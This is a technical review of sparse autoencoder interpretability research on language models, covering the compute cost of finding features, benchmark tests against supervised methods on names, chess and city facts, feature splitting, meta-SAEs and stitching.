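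The researchers offered a tentative explanation based on Zipf's law, a pattern in word counts and many other kinds of data in which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE with *N* live latents uses them to represent the *N* most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and the team couldn't tell which rarity mattered. If it was rarity in the SAEs' text, this rule would be less worrying, because researchers could get a missing latent by training the SAE on more text about that subject.

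### Concepts without a latent of their own

Templeton and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with no latent for a concept can still specify it through a combination of other latents. For example, an SAE with one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state could identify New York City by activating both. The London result therefore doesn't show that the reconstruction lost information about 40% of the boroughs.

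This is somewhat reassuring if the aim is accurate reconstruction, but less so if the aim is a readable list of everything the model represents. Someone searching the list for New York City would find no entry and would have to know which combination of latents to look for.

Not all of a larger SAE's extra latents fill such gaps. Some represented finer versions of concepts that the smaller SAEs already had, as when one latent for San Francisco became eleven. Others were new, such as a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger SAEs that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

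### The cost of finding the rest

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even at the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and didn't know how they would recognise a complete set. They expected that finding every feature at every layer would take much more computation than training the model, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

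The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents, *N*, multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a concept must appear in the training data some fixed number of times before the SAE learns a latent for it, the number of tokens needed is proportional to *N*, and the compute is proportional to *N*². Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply the compute by about 83², or nearly 7,000.

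A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how training an SAE could take more compute than training the model. Suppose the model's residual stream has 8,000 dimensions. A standard transformer layer of that width has about 12 × 8,000² parameters, or 768 million. An SAE with a billion latents needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction for each one, or 16 trillion parameters in total, about 20,000 times as many as the layer. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for the SAE to use no more compute than the layer, it would have to train on one 20,000th of the model's data. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the SAE could train on only 500 million, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear in them.

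Efficient code reduces the compute needed to train a large SAE, but only by a constant factor. Nearly all latents are inactive on any given token, so most of the arithmetic involves zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips much of it, which in theory cuts training compute by up to a factor of six. Most of the remaining computation is in the encoder, which still has to evaluate every latent to determine which are active. Both teams hoped to reduce this with a mixture of experts, a design that sends each activation to only a small part of the network. Anthropic's team also hoped to find ways of learning rare features from less data.

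### GPT-4: 98.2% and 10%

Gao and colleagues trained their SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but when GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructions, its loss was only as good as that of a language model that would take 10% of GPT-4's computation to train.

Both figures measure the same loss against different baselines. Loss recovered compares it with the loss after zeroing the activation, which is enormous for the residual stream. Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-4's normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% means the reconstruction causes only 1.8% of this rise of 10, so the loss with the SAE in place is 2.18.

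An increase of 0.18 can be significant, even though it is much smaller than an increase of 10, because a language model's loss falls very slowly as developers use more computation to train it. Lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2 may take ten times as much computation. In that case, the SAE has undone the benefit of the last 90% of the training computation.

Gao and colleagues considered the comparison with training compute more natural, and gave the 98.2% only in a footnote, for completeness. That comparison is easier to interpret, but it still describes an average, so GPT-4 running on reconstructions might be worse than the smaller model at some tasks and better at others. The SAE could also have been better, but the team lacked the compute to train it until it stopped improving.

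More latents would help, but they would take more compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If compute is proportional to latents times tokens, it grows as $n^{1.65}$, so ten times as many latents need about 45 times as much compute. The *N*² in Anthropic's argument is steeper, but it describes learning rare concepts rather than reducing average error. An SAE's average error can stop improving before the SAE has seen enough examples of very rare concepts. Gao and colleagues noted that their trend must eventually break down, because the amount of data per latent would otherwise shrink towards zero. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

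OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post accompanying the paper, suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take "billions or trillions of features", which would be challenging even with the new methods. If the trend held that far, training an SAE with a billion latents would take about 900 times as much compute as training one with 16 million, and an SAE with a trillion would take about 80 million times as much. The post also acknowledged that many of the existing latents were hard to interpret, so adding more would not necessarily make the model's concepts readable.

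### A reader's check on the safety latents

Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, examined whether a larger SAE finds what a smaller one found, whereas the London test concerned concepts that the SAE should have found. AIZI also doubted that the well-known Golden Gate Bridge latent was labeled correctly. For the comparison, AIZI used an appendix in which Anthropic's team had listed latents that might matter for safety. The list included 22 from the SAE with 1 million latents, and AIZI searched the entries from the SAE with 34 million for a counterpart to each.

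Seven of the 22 latents had a match. For example, "Villainous plots to take over the world" matched "Expressions of desire to seize power". The 15 without a match included latents for phishing attacks, betrayal and spying on someone without their knowledge. AIZI took this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, and worried that an SAE may find or miss a crucial feature depending on the random numbers used to start its training.

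A commenter replied that the list was not exhaustive, and bet with 80% confidence that searching the full 34-million-latent SAE would find counterparts for at least some of the missing latents. Outsiders could not run that search, so settling the bet required Anthropic's help. AIZI accepted that the list might be incomplete but wondered how the team had compiled it, since it contained some neatly matched pairs that random browsing would be unlikely to produce.

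The reply is convincing. Anthropic's team presented the appendix as a larger set of potentially relevant latents, not as a complete list, so a latent's absence from it is weak evidence that the SAE lacks that latent. The count also depends on the judge, because the matches were loose. For example, the main text of Anthropic's paper describes latents in the 34-million SAE for treacherous turns and scam emails, which a generous judge might have matched with betrayal and phishing. The more systematic comparison by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, on embedding models, gave a much higher figure of about 70%.

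Another commenter, a co-author of AIZI's, suggested addressing missing latents by training the SAE on many texts about the topic of interest. The commenter's team had trained an SAE only on chess data, and all its latents concerned chess. AIZI agreed with the intuition and proposed testing it by varying the mix of English and Arabic text until a latent for Arabic appeared. This approach would make particular concepts easier to find, but researchers would have to know in advance what to look for, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

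Others in the thread tried to estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet might have. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so they assumed it resembled Llama 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions. The results varied widely:

- If the number of things a model can know grows with the square of the residual stream's width, the total is about 67 million.
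- If each feature takes up as many parameters as the residual stream has dimensions, it is about 8.5 million.
- If the model has memorised 6 billion bits of information and each feature accounts for 12 of them, it is about 500 million.

By the first two estimates, Anthropic's largest SAE was either within a factor of six of the total number of features or already past it. By the third, it had about one-fortieth of the total. The person who proposed the third estimate doubted that SAEs would work at all at that scale, or that scaling them up would ever capture every feature.

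### Costs and coverage since then

Later projects covered many more layers, but with much smaller SAEs. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released a collection for Gemma 2, its family of open models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and some layers of the 27-billion one. Training them took about 15% of the computation used to train the 9-billion model, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Covering every layer can therefore take less computation than training the model, provided the SAEs are small. The whole collection had a little over 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping, about as many as Anthropic had put into a single SAE.

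The successor, released in December 2025, extends this approach to five Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. At most layers, the SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. SAEs with a million latents exist only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model.

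Later work reduced some of the computation required. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained models similar to SAEs that span several layers at once. With ordinary code, the computation for these models grows with the square of the number of layers. The team adapted OpenAI's method of skipping zeros so that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead. They still said that a full set of good SAEs takes a lot of resources compared with probes or steering vectors, which researchers can make for one concept at a time.

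None of this brought anyone much closer to a complete list of features. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma 3, which nobody has established, an SAE with a million live latents should have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears about once in a million tokens. In May 2024, Anthropic's largest SAE already included concepts about 12 times rarer, but it still lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs.

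## May to September 2024: tests on tasks with known answers

Researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found a model's features, because nobody has a list of those features. Between May and September 2024, three groups instead tested SAEs on narrow tasks whose relevant features they could work out in advance. The tasks involved sentences with two names in them, board games, and the locations of cities. Each study used a method trained with labels as the benchmark for the SAEs.

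### A supervised dictionary for two names

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on a task called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should predict "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped how GPT-2 small does this. Some of its attention heads (the units of an attention layer) detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which name comes first.

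For each relevant head, the team built a dictionary from 20,000 labelled sentences. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \mathrm{IO=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They did the same for every subject name and for both orders. An activation should then be close to the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change Mary to Alex inside the model, one subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Alex vector. Simple averages work because the team varied the attributes independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, the Mary vector would contain part of the John vector, and separating them would require a least-squares fit. *SAGE* (2024) used a least-squares fit to extend the method to larger SAEs.

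### How the SAEs compared

Makelov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, some on the task's own sentences and others on general web text. They tested approximation by replacing the real activations with reconstructions and measuring how strongly the model preferred the right name. They also kept only the reconstruction error, to see whether it contained information the task needs. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. The SAEs trained on the task were significantly worse but still usable, and the ones trained on web text were even worse.

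To test control, the researchers tried to change one attribute inside the model. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same token as it did when given the real activation from a sentence with that attribute changed. Exchanging one supervised vector for another succeeded more than 80% of the time. Because an SAE might represent the name Mary with several latents, an algorithm searched, for each sentence, for the latents whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the target. The researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for each combination of names and order could pass the test by replacing the whole reconstruction at once.

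Edits using the task-trained SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they required more changes than edits using the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on web text, edits often required changing 32 or more latents, and some replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. As a control, the team also trained SAEs on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. These were much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs, but about as good as those trained on web text.

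The interpretability results were better. The team scored each latent against simple descriptions, such as "the indirect object is Mary", using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of the latent's firings that fit the description, and $R$ is recall, the share of fitting cases on which the latent fires. Many latents scored highly, and what they responded to matched the known roles of the heads. So an SAE's latents could be readable but work poorly for changing the model's behaviour.

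The conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), added gated and TopK SAEs and reported less negative results. With edits limited to two latents, ordinary SAEs were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. This suggests that part of the problem in May 2024 was the SAE designs of the time. However, the successful SAEs had trained on the task's own sentences, and the TopK ones used three active latents per activation, to match the supervised dictionary. A second task used a small model trained on children's stories, with TopK SAEs trained on the model's general data. Changing as many as eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

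### Occlusion and over-splitting

One attention head in layer 10 represents both the subject's name and the indirect object's name, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's answer. Yet the task-trained SAEs learned latents almost exclusively for indirect objects. Across 16 combinations of SAE size and penalty weight, the highest share of names with a reasonably accurate latent (an F1 of at least 0.5) was 85% for names as indirect objects and 10% for the same names as subjects. Makelov and colleagues called this feature occlusion.

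They noticed that the supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When they shrank the indirect-object vectors inside the activations, the SAEs found more of the subject names. This fits the training loss, which favors stronger features. The earlier shrinkage calculation implies that a latent representing a single feature of strength $a$, and firing at its best strength, lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.49 for a feature of strength 1.2 but only 0.25 for one of strength 1. This explains a preference for the stronger feature, but not why the SAEs missed nearly all the subjects, since even the smallest SAE had 1,024 latents and the dataset had only 216 names.

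The same SAEs had the opposite problem with name order. Name order has two values, so two latents would be enough, but the SAEs often used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common apart from the order. Bricken and colleagues had also seen their base64 latent split, but into parts with recognisable meanings.

Overfitting does not fully explain these splits, because SAEs trained from different random starts or on different data produced similar latents more often than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues also simulated activations drawn from two random clusters. An SAE with many randomly placed latents could get a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. This held for any penalty weight and even with unlimited data, so more training data would not remove the incentive to split. They did not necessarily count the splits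 as a failure, since the order of the names might not be part of the sparsest description of the model's state.

### Chess and Othello

In August, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small language models trained only on transcripts of chess or Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the models' activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers.

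Their first measure, coverage, uses a list of properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. For each property, they found the latent with the highest F1 score, and they averaged these scores over the list. For their second measure, board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find which properties each latent indicated with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predicted a property whenever any latent indicating it fired, and scored the resulting board.

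| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top row shows that the SAEs' scores depend mostly on what the models learned, not just on patterns in the transcripts. The probes show that the activations contain almost all the information about the board, and that the SAEs missed some of it.

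Latents for combinations of pieces could explain why coverage is much lower than reconstruction. Suppose a latent fires only when White has a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4. It is perfectly precise for the knight, but if it fires on only 30% of the boards with that knight, its F1 is 0.46. Many such latents could together rebuild the board even though none of them represents the knight alone. The L1 penalty encourages such latents. When two perpendicular features of strength 1 are active together, the penalty is 2 if each has its own latent, but only about 1.41 if a single latent points midway between them. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and Imran, 2025) took a more favourable view of SAEs, arguing that they give a more disentangled picture of an Othello model than linear probes do.

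Karvonen and colleagues also wanted a better way to compare SAEs. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on their measures than those with 4,096, while L0 and loss recovered showed no difference. But in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the measures did not clearly separate newer designs, perhaps because the chess model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Researchers still use the approach. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess transformer, chose among SAEs by checking their latents against 93 labelled chess concepts, because reconstruction loss alone did not show whether an SAE had captured the structure of the game.

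### Countries and continents

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) evaluated SAEs that other groups had already released. It tested whether their latents separate a city's country from its continent, using data from RAVEL, a benchmark for disentangling related facts.

Suppose a researcher takes a prompt about Toronto and gives the model's "country" features the values they have for Tokyo. The model should now give Toronto's country as Japan but its continent still as North America. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask to choose which features to swap, then averaged the model's accuracy on the fact that should change with its accuracy on the fact that should stay the same. They used 40 cities that GPT-2 small answered correctly about, which gave 1,600 pairs for each kind of edit.

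They compared the SAEs with neurons, meaning the raw coordinates of the residual stream, and with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activation space in which swapping some coordinates changes one fact and leaves the other alone. The table gives percentages for country edits. Separation scores for continent edits were within five points of the country scores, but the share of city knowledge kept sometimes differed much more. For example, Apollo's end-to-end SAE at layer 1 kept 35% in the continent test and 67% in the country test.

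| Features | Separation score, layer 1 | Separation score, layer 5 | City knowledge kept after reconstruction, layer 1 | City knowledge kept after reconstruction, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
| Apollo's end-to-end SAE | 54 | 44 | 67 | 83 |
| Apollo's end-to-end SAE, variant that also matches later layers | 59 | 44 | 1 | 84 |

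Only OpenAI's SAE matched the neurons' score, which is less impressive than it seems. For country edits at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The country then changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent stayed correct only 46% of the time. Swapping the entire activation would give a similar pattern, because the continent would stay correct only when both cities were on the same continent. A score near 70 is therefore weak evidence of any separation between country and continent.

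The last two columns show that average loss can hide damage to particular knowledge. None of Bloom's SAEs raised GPT-2's overall loss by more than about 0.3, but the one at layer 1 removed nearly half of the model's knowledge of these cities' countries. The 1% for Apollo's variant is harder to interpret, because 86% of country edits with the same SAE produced the intended country.

### Whether these were the model's own features

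All three studies face the objection that the experimenters chose which features the SAEs should find. A model might represent a chessboard by attacking patterns, or a city by something other than its country, and an SAE that correctly found those features would still get a low score. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this risk.

Their answer is the most developed of the three. They took their attributes from earlier research on how GPT-2 small performs the task, and the supervised dictionary's success is evidence that the activations break down into these attributes. They tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better. Their control test can also use any of an SAE's latents, so it does not require one latent per name. They conceded that a quite different description might fit the model equally well.

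Chaudhary and Geiger's mask was similarly free to choose any group of latents. The success of DAS shows that directions separating country from continent exist, so an SAE could have found them. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because DAS trained on labelled examples of this task, and the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities.

Karvonen and colleagues accepted that their measures were sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. The probes show that information about each square is present, but not that the model uses it in that form. Makelov and colleagues later raised this concern about both other studies. The concern matters most for coverage, which is higher when there is a one-to-one match with the researchers' list. That September, another group used a property that leaves less room for dispute, the first letter of a word.

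The objection also matters less for using an SAE than for judging whether the SAE is correct. Someone who wants to change which name the model predicts needs latents that make this possible, whatever the model's natural units are.

### Larger models and synthetic data

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues ran similar tests on larger models in *MIB* (2025), using the Gemma Scope SAEs and a comparable set for Llama. One test looked for features that hold the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over layers in Llama 3.1 8B, edits had the intended effect 74% of the time with DAS, 69% with neurons and 55% with SAE latents. Across the benchmark, SAE latents were no better than neurons.

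Researchers also tested whether these methods could find the "carry the one" step in addition. If the model is computing 17 + 25 and researchers swap in the carry value from 30 + 47, which is zero, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B, DAS, neurons and SAE latents all succeeded only 31% to 33% of the time. Because even DAS, the supervised method, did this badly, the result is weak evidence about SAEs. The researchers may have guessed wrongly about how the model adds, or the model's variables may not lie along straight directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that non-linear methods did substantially better on this part of the benchmark.

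Synthetic data avoids both problems, since researchers choose the features and make them linear. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like those they expected in language. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes, so SAEs fall short even when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, which encourages them to mix features, but the researchers argued that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than there are features. They also admitted that nobody knows how to set the number of features or their correlations realistically.

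Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the shortage of latents by giving SAEs 3,200 latents for 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about two-thirds of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These figures look much worse than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's F1 of 0.88 partly because they count every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent against its closest feature, so features that no latent matched did not lower the score.

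Korznikov and colleagues also ran a RAVEL test on Gemma 2 2B. SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. In Makelov and colleagues' control test, however, freezing the decoder had made SAEs trained on the task clearly worse. Random variation in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the RAVEL result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that RAVEL's separation score, by then part of the SAEBench test suite, barely changed when he repeated the evaluation with new random seeds. But he could not check that score against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model that knows facts about cities.

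## August 2024: latents that break down into smaller parts

A latent can respond to only one recognisable concept without being a basic unit. For example, one that fires only on red triangles is monosemantic, but it combines a colour with a shape. Many researchers had treated monosemantic latents as atomic, perhaps because directions in sparse dictionary learning are traditionally called "atoms". Leask and colleagues tested this assumption, publishing their first results in August 2024 and a fuller paper in February 2025. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and concluded that SAEs don't find such a set.

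### Feature splitting

The first clue was feature splitting, as seen in the base64 latents and in Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco latent, which became two latents in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues measured how closely latents were related by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away, and one for the Isle of Skye further still.

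One interpretation is that the model has separate features for, say, Alcatraz and the Presidio, which a small SAE combines and a larger one distinguishes. If so, splitting should eventually stop. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (July 2024) suggested that a concept with seven mutually exclusive values might split into three latents, then seven, and stay at seven however large the SAE became.

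The other reading is that the divisions are arbitrary, and the number of San Francisco latents depends mainly on how many latents the SAE has in total.

The L1 penalty in the training loss gives some support to the second reading, because it encourages latents for combinations, as in the chess example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. A larger SAE has room for more of these combinations, so increasing an SAE's size might move its latents further from the model's basic units.

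### SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder

To look for parts inside latents, Leask and colleagues trained what they called a meta-SAE. They started with an ordinary SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. They set aside the text and the activations and used its 49,152 decoder directions as the training data for a second SAE. This SAE learned to rebuild each direction $d_i$ from a few directions of its own:

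$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j m_{ij}\,e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $m_{ij}$ is how strongly latent $i$ uses it, and $b$ is a bias. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used four per latent on average. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE broke it down as follows:

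| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

All six make sense, although Einstein is better known for relativity than for electricity. The researchers attributed this to relativity being a rarer subject, which a small dictionary doesn't include. The breakdown is also incomplete. If the six directions were exactly perpendicular, they would account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. The researchers acknowledged that the rest might be unique to Einstein or might break down further.

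Other decompositions were less tidy. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The most common meta-latent, which was active on 2% of the latents, had no clear meaning.

For a broader test, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents that made up a latent and asked it which of five descriptions matched that latent. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the decompositions are meaningful, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers described random latents, and GPT-4o-mini had written each meta-latent's explanation after seeing the latents that used it, including the correct one.

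The researchers also used meta-latents to study how latents split in larger SAEs. An SAE with 24,576 latents had one for the word "talk", which used a single meta-latent for speaking. In the SAE twice as large, this latent split into seven, most of which kept the speaking meta-latent and added others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for the start of a sentence. The researchers suspected that this apparent composition was largely a result of how they had trained the meta-SAE used here. They had trained it on SAEs of eight sizes at once, so a direction that recurred at several sizes appeared in the data several times and was more likely to get its own meta-latent.

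Most meta-latents had close counterparts in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. The meta-SAE performed only slightly worse when the team replaced its directions with the nearest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained its encoder. The parts of a large SAE's latents are therefore much like the latents of a small SAE. The researchers didn't claim that these parts were the model's true atoms.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) turned the method into a training penalty. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which is penalized when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its decoder directions. In GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced a measure of how strongly latents fire together by 7.5%. With the penalty, the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without it.

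### Moving Tokyo to the eurozone

If latents have parts, editing a part should change one fact about a subject and leave others alone. The August 2024 experiments tested this on a small scale with GPT-2 small, using a simplified version of the RAVEL city task. The SAE had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris latent gave Tokyo all four Parisian attributes the team checked.

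The researchers then rebuilt the Tokyo latent from its meta-latents, leaving out the ones for city references, names starting with T, and Japan, and adding one associated with Romance languages. The table shows the log-probability of the correct answer for Tokyo minus that of the answer for Paris, so a negative number means the model preferred the answer for Paris.

| Attribute | No edit | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
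|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

After the edit, the model's top answers for Tokyo were French as the language and the euro as the currency, but still Japan as the country and Asia as the continent. The edit only partly separated these facts. It was supposed to preserve the country, but Japan went from more than 300 times as likely as France to less than three times as likely.

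The researchers found this edit by trying all of the more than 100 combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. With only four attributes, some combinations would probably separate the attributes by luck. One successful edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", which the researchers found hard to explain. They reported results for only one pair of cities. Even without an edit, the log-probability of "Japan" was about −11, or roughly one chance in 70,000, so the test compared answers the model would almost never have written. The researchers called it an informal case study, and it is best read as showing that editing meta-latents can sometimes make finer changes than editing whole latents.

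### Whether an ideal dictionary would break down too

One commenter doubted that the decompositions showed a fault in SAEs. The commenter argued that even with a perfect dictionary of the model's features, one could probably train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE that dropped rare properties with little added error. The commenter also wanted a mathematical criterion for a good dictionary, since one can just as easily describe a large SAE's latents as combinations of a smaller SAE's.

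One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. The researcher wasn't sure that such a dictionary was possible or even desirable.

A rough calculation supports part of this reply. If the 49,152 decoder directions were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would account for only about 5% of each direction's squared length. Training the meta-latents would raise that share, but each one would have to help reconstruct about 85 latents, and no single direction can lie close to 85 unrelated ones. The 55% figure therefore means the decoder directions share a lot of structure, and compression alone doesn't explain the result.

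But shared structure does not show that the model computes with the smaller parts. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein and still place that feature's direction close to those for physics and Germany, perhaps because later layers process them similarly. The best dictionary for that model would contain related directions, and a meta-SAE would break them down just as easily. Ruling this out would take evidence from the model's behaviour, and the Tokyo edit is too small a test to provide it. The experiments do undermine the assumption that a latent with a single clear meaning must be indivisible.

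### Moving latents between SAEs

A larger SAE might contain only finer versions of a smaller one's latents, or it might also contain information the smaller one lacks. Stitching, which Bussmann and Leask introduced in their July post, distinguishes these cases by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error.

Adding a latent to the smaller SAE lowers the error if the latent supplies missing information. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the stitched SAE includes it twice and the error rises. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along some direction and the smaller SAE already supplies 2.8. Adding a similar latent that supplies another 2.9 brings the total to 5.7, so the error along that direction grows from 0.2 to 2.7.

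Testing every combination would take too long, so for each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. In GPT-2 small, this threshold predicted fairly well whether adding the latent would help. For two Gemma Scope SAEs they had to lower it to 0.4, so the cutoff depends on the model.

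They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents in detail. The larger one had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

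A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts rather than be added alongside them. The researchers linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole, which almost always reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they moved in small steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. The workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024) reported the same two kinds of latent in Pythia-410M.

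In some groups, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a blue-square latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". This differs from the usual picture of splitting, in which one broad latent divides into several narrow ones.

The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, just as the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for some London boroughs. Adding latents kept reducing the error, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, though this doesn't prove that every SAE must be incomplete. The larger SAEs also contained more latents that looked like combinations. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a dictionary that is both complete and atomic, and advised researchers to try several sizes for each task. In their own tests, the best size for classifying text with a single latent varied from one dataset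 to another.

### The case for larger SAEs with more active latents

In Peng and colleagues' explanation of splitting, atoms exist and large SAEs eventually recover them. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats, and "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. An SAE with one latent for these features learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general pet latent disappears. With three, it can represent each feature separately, and the general latent returns.

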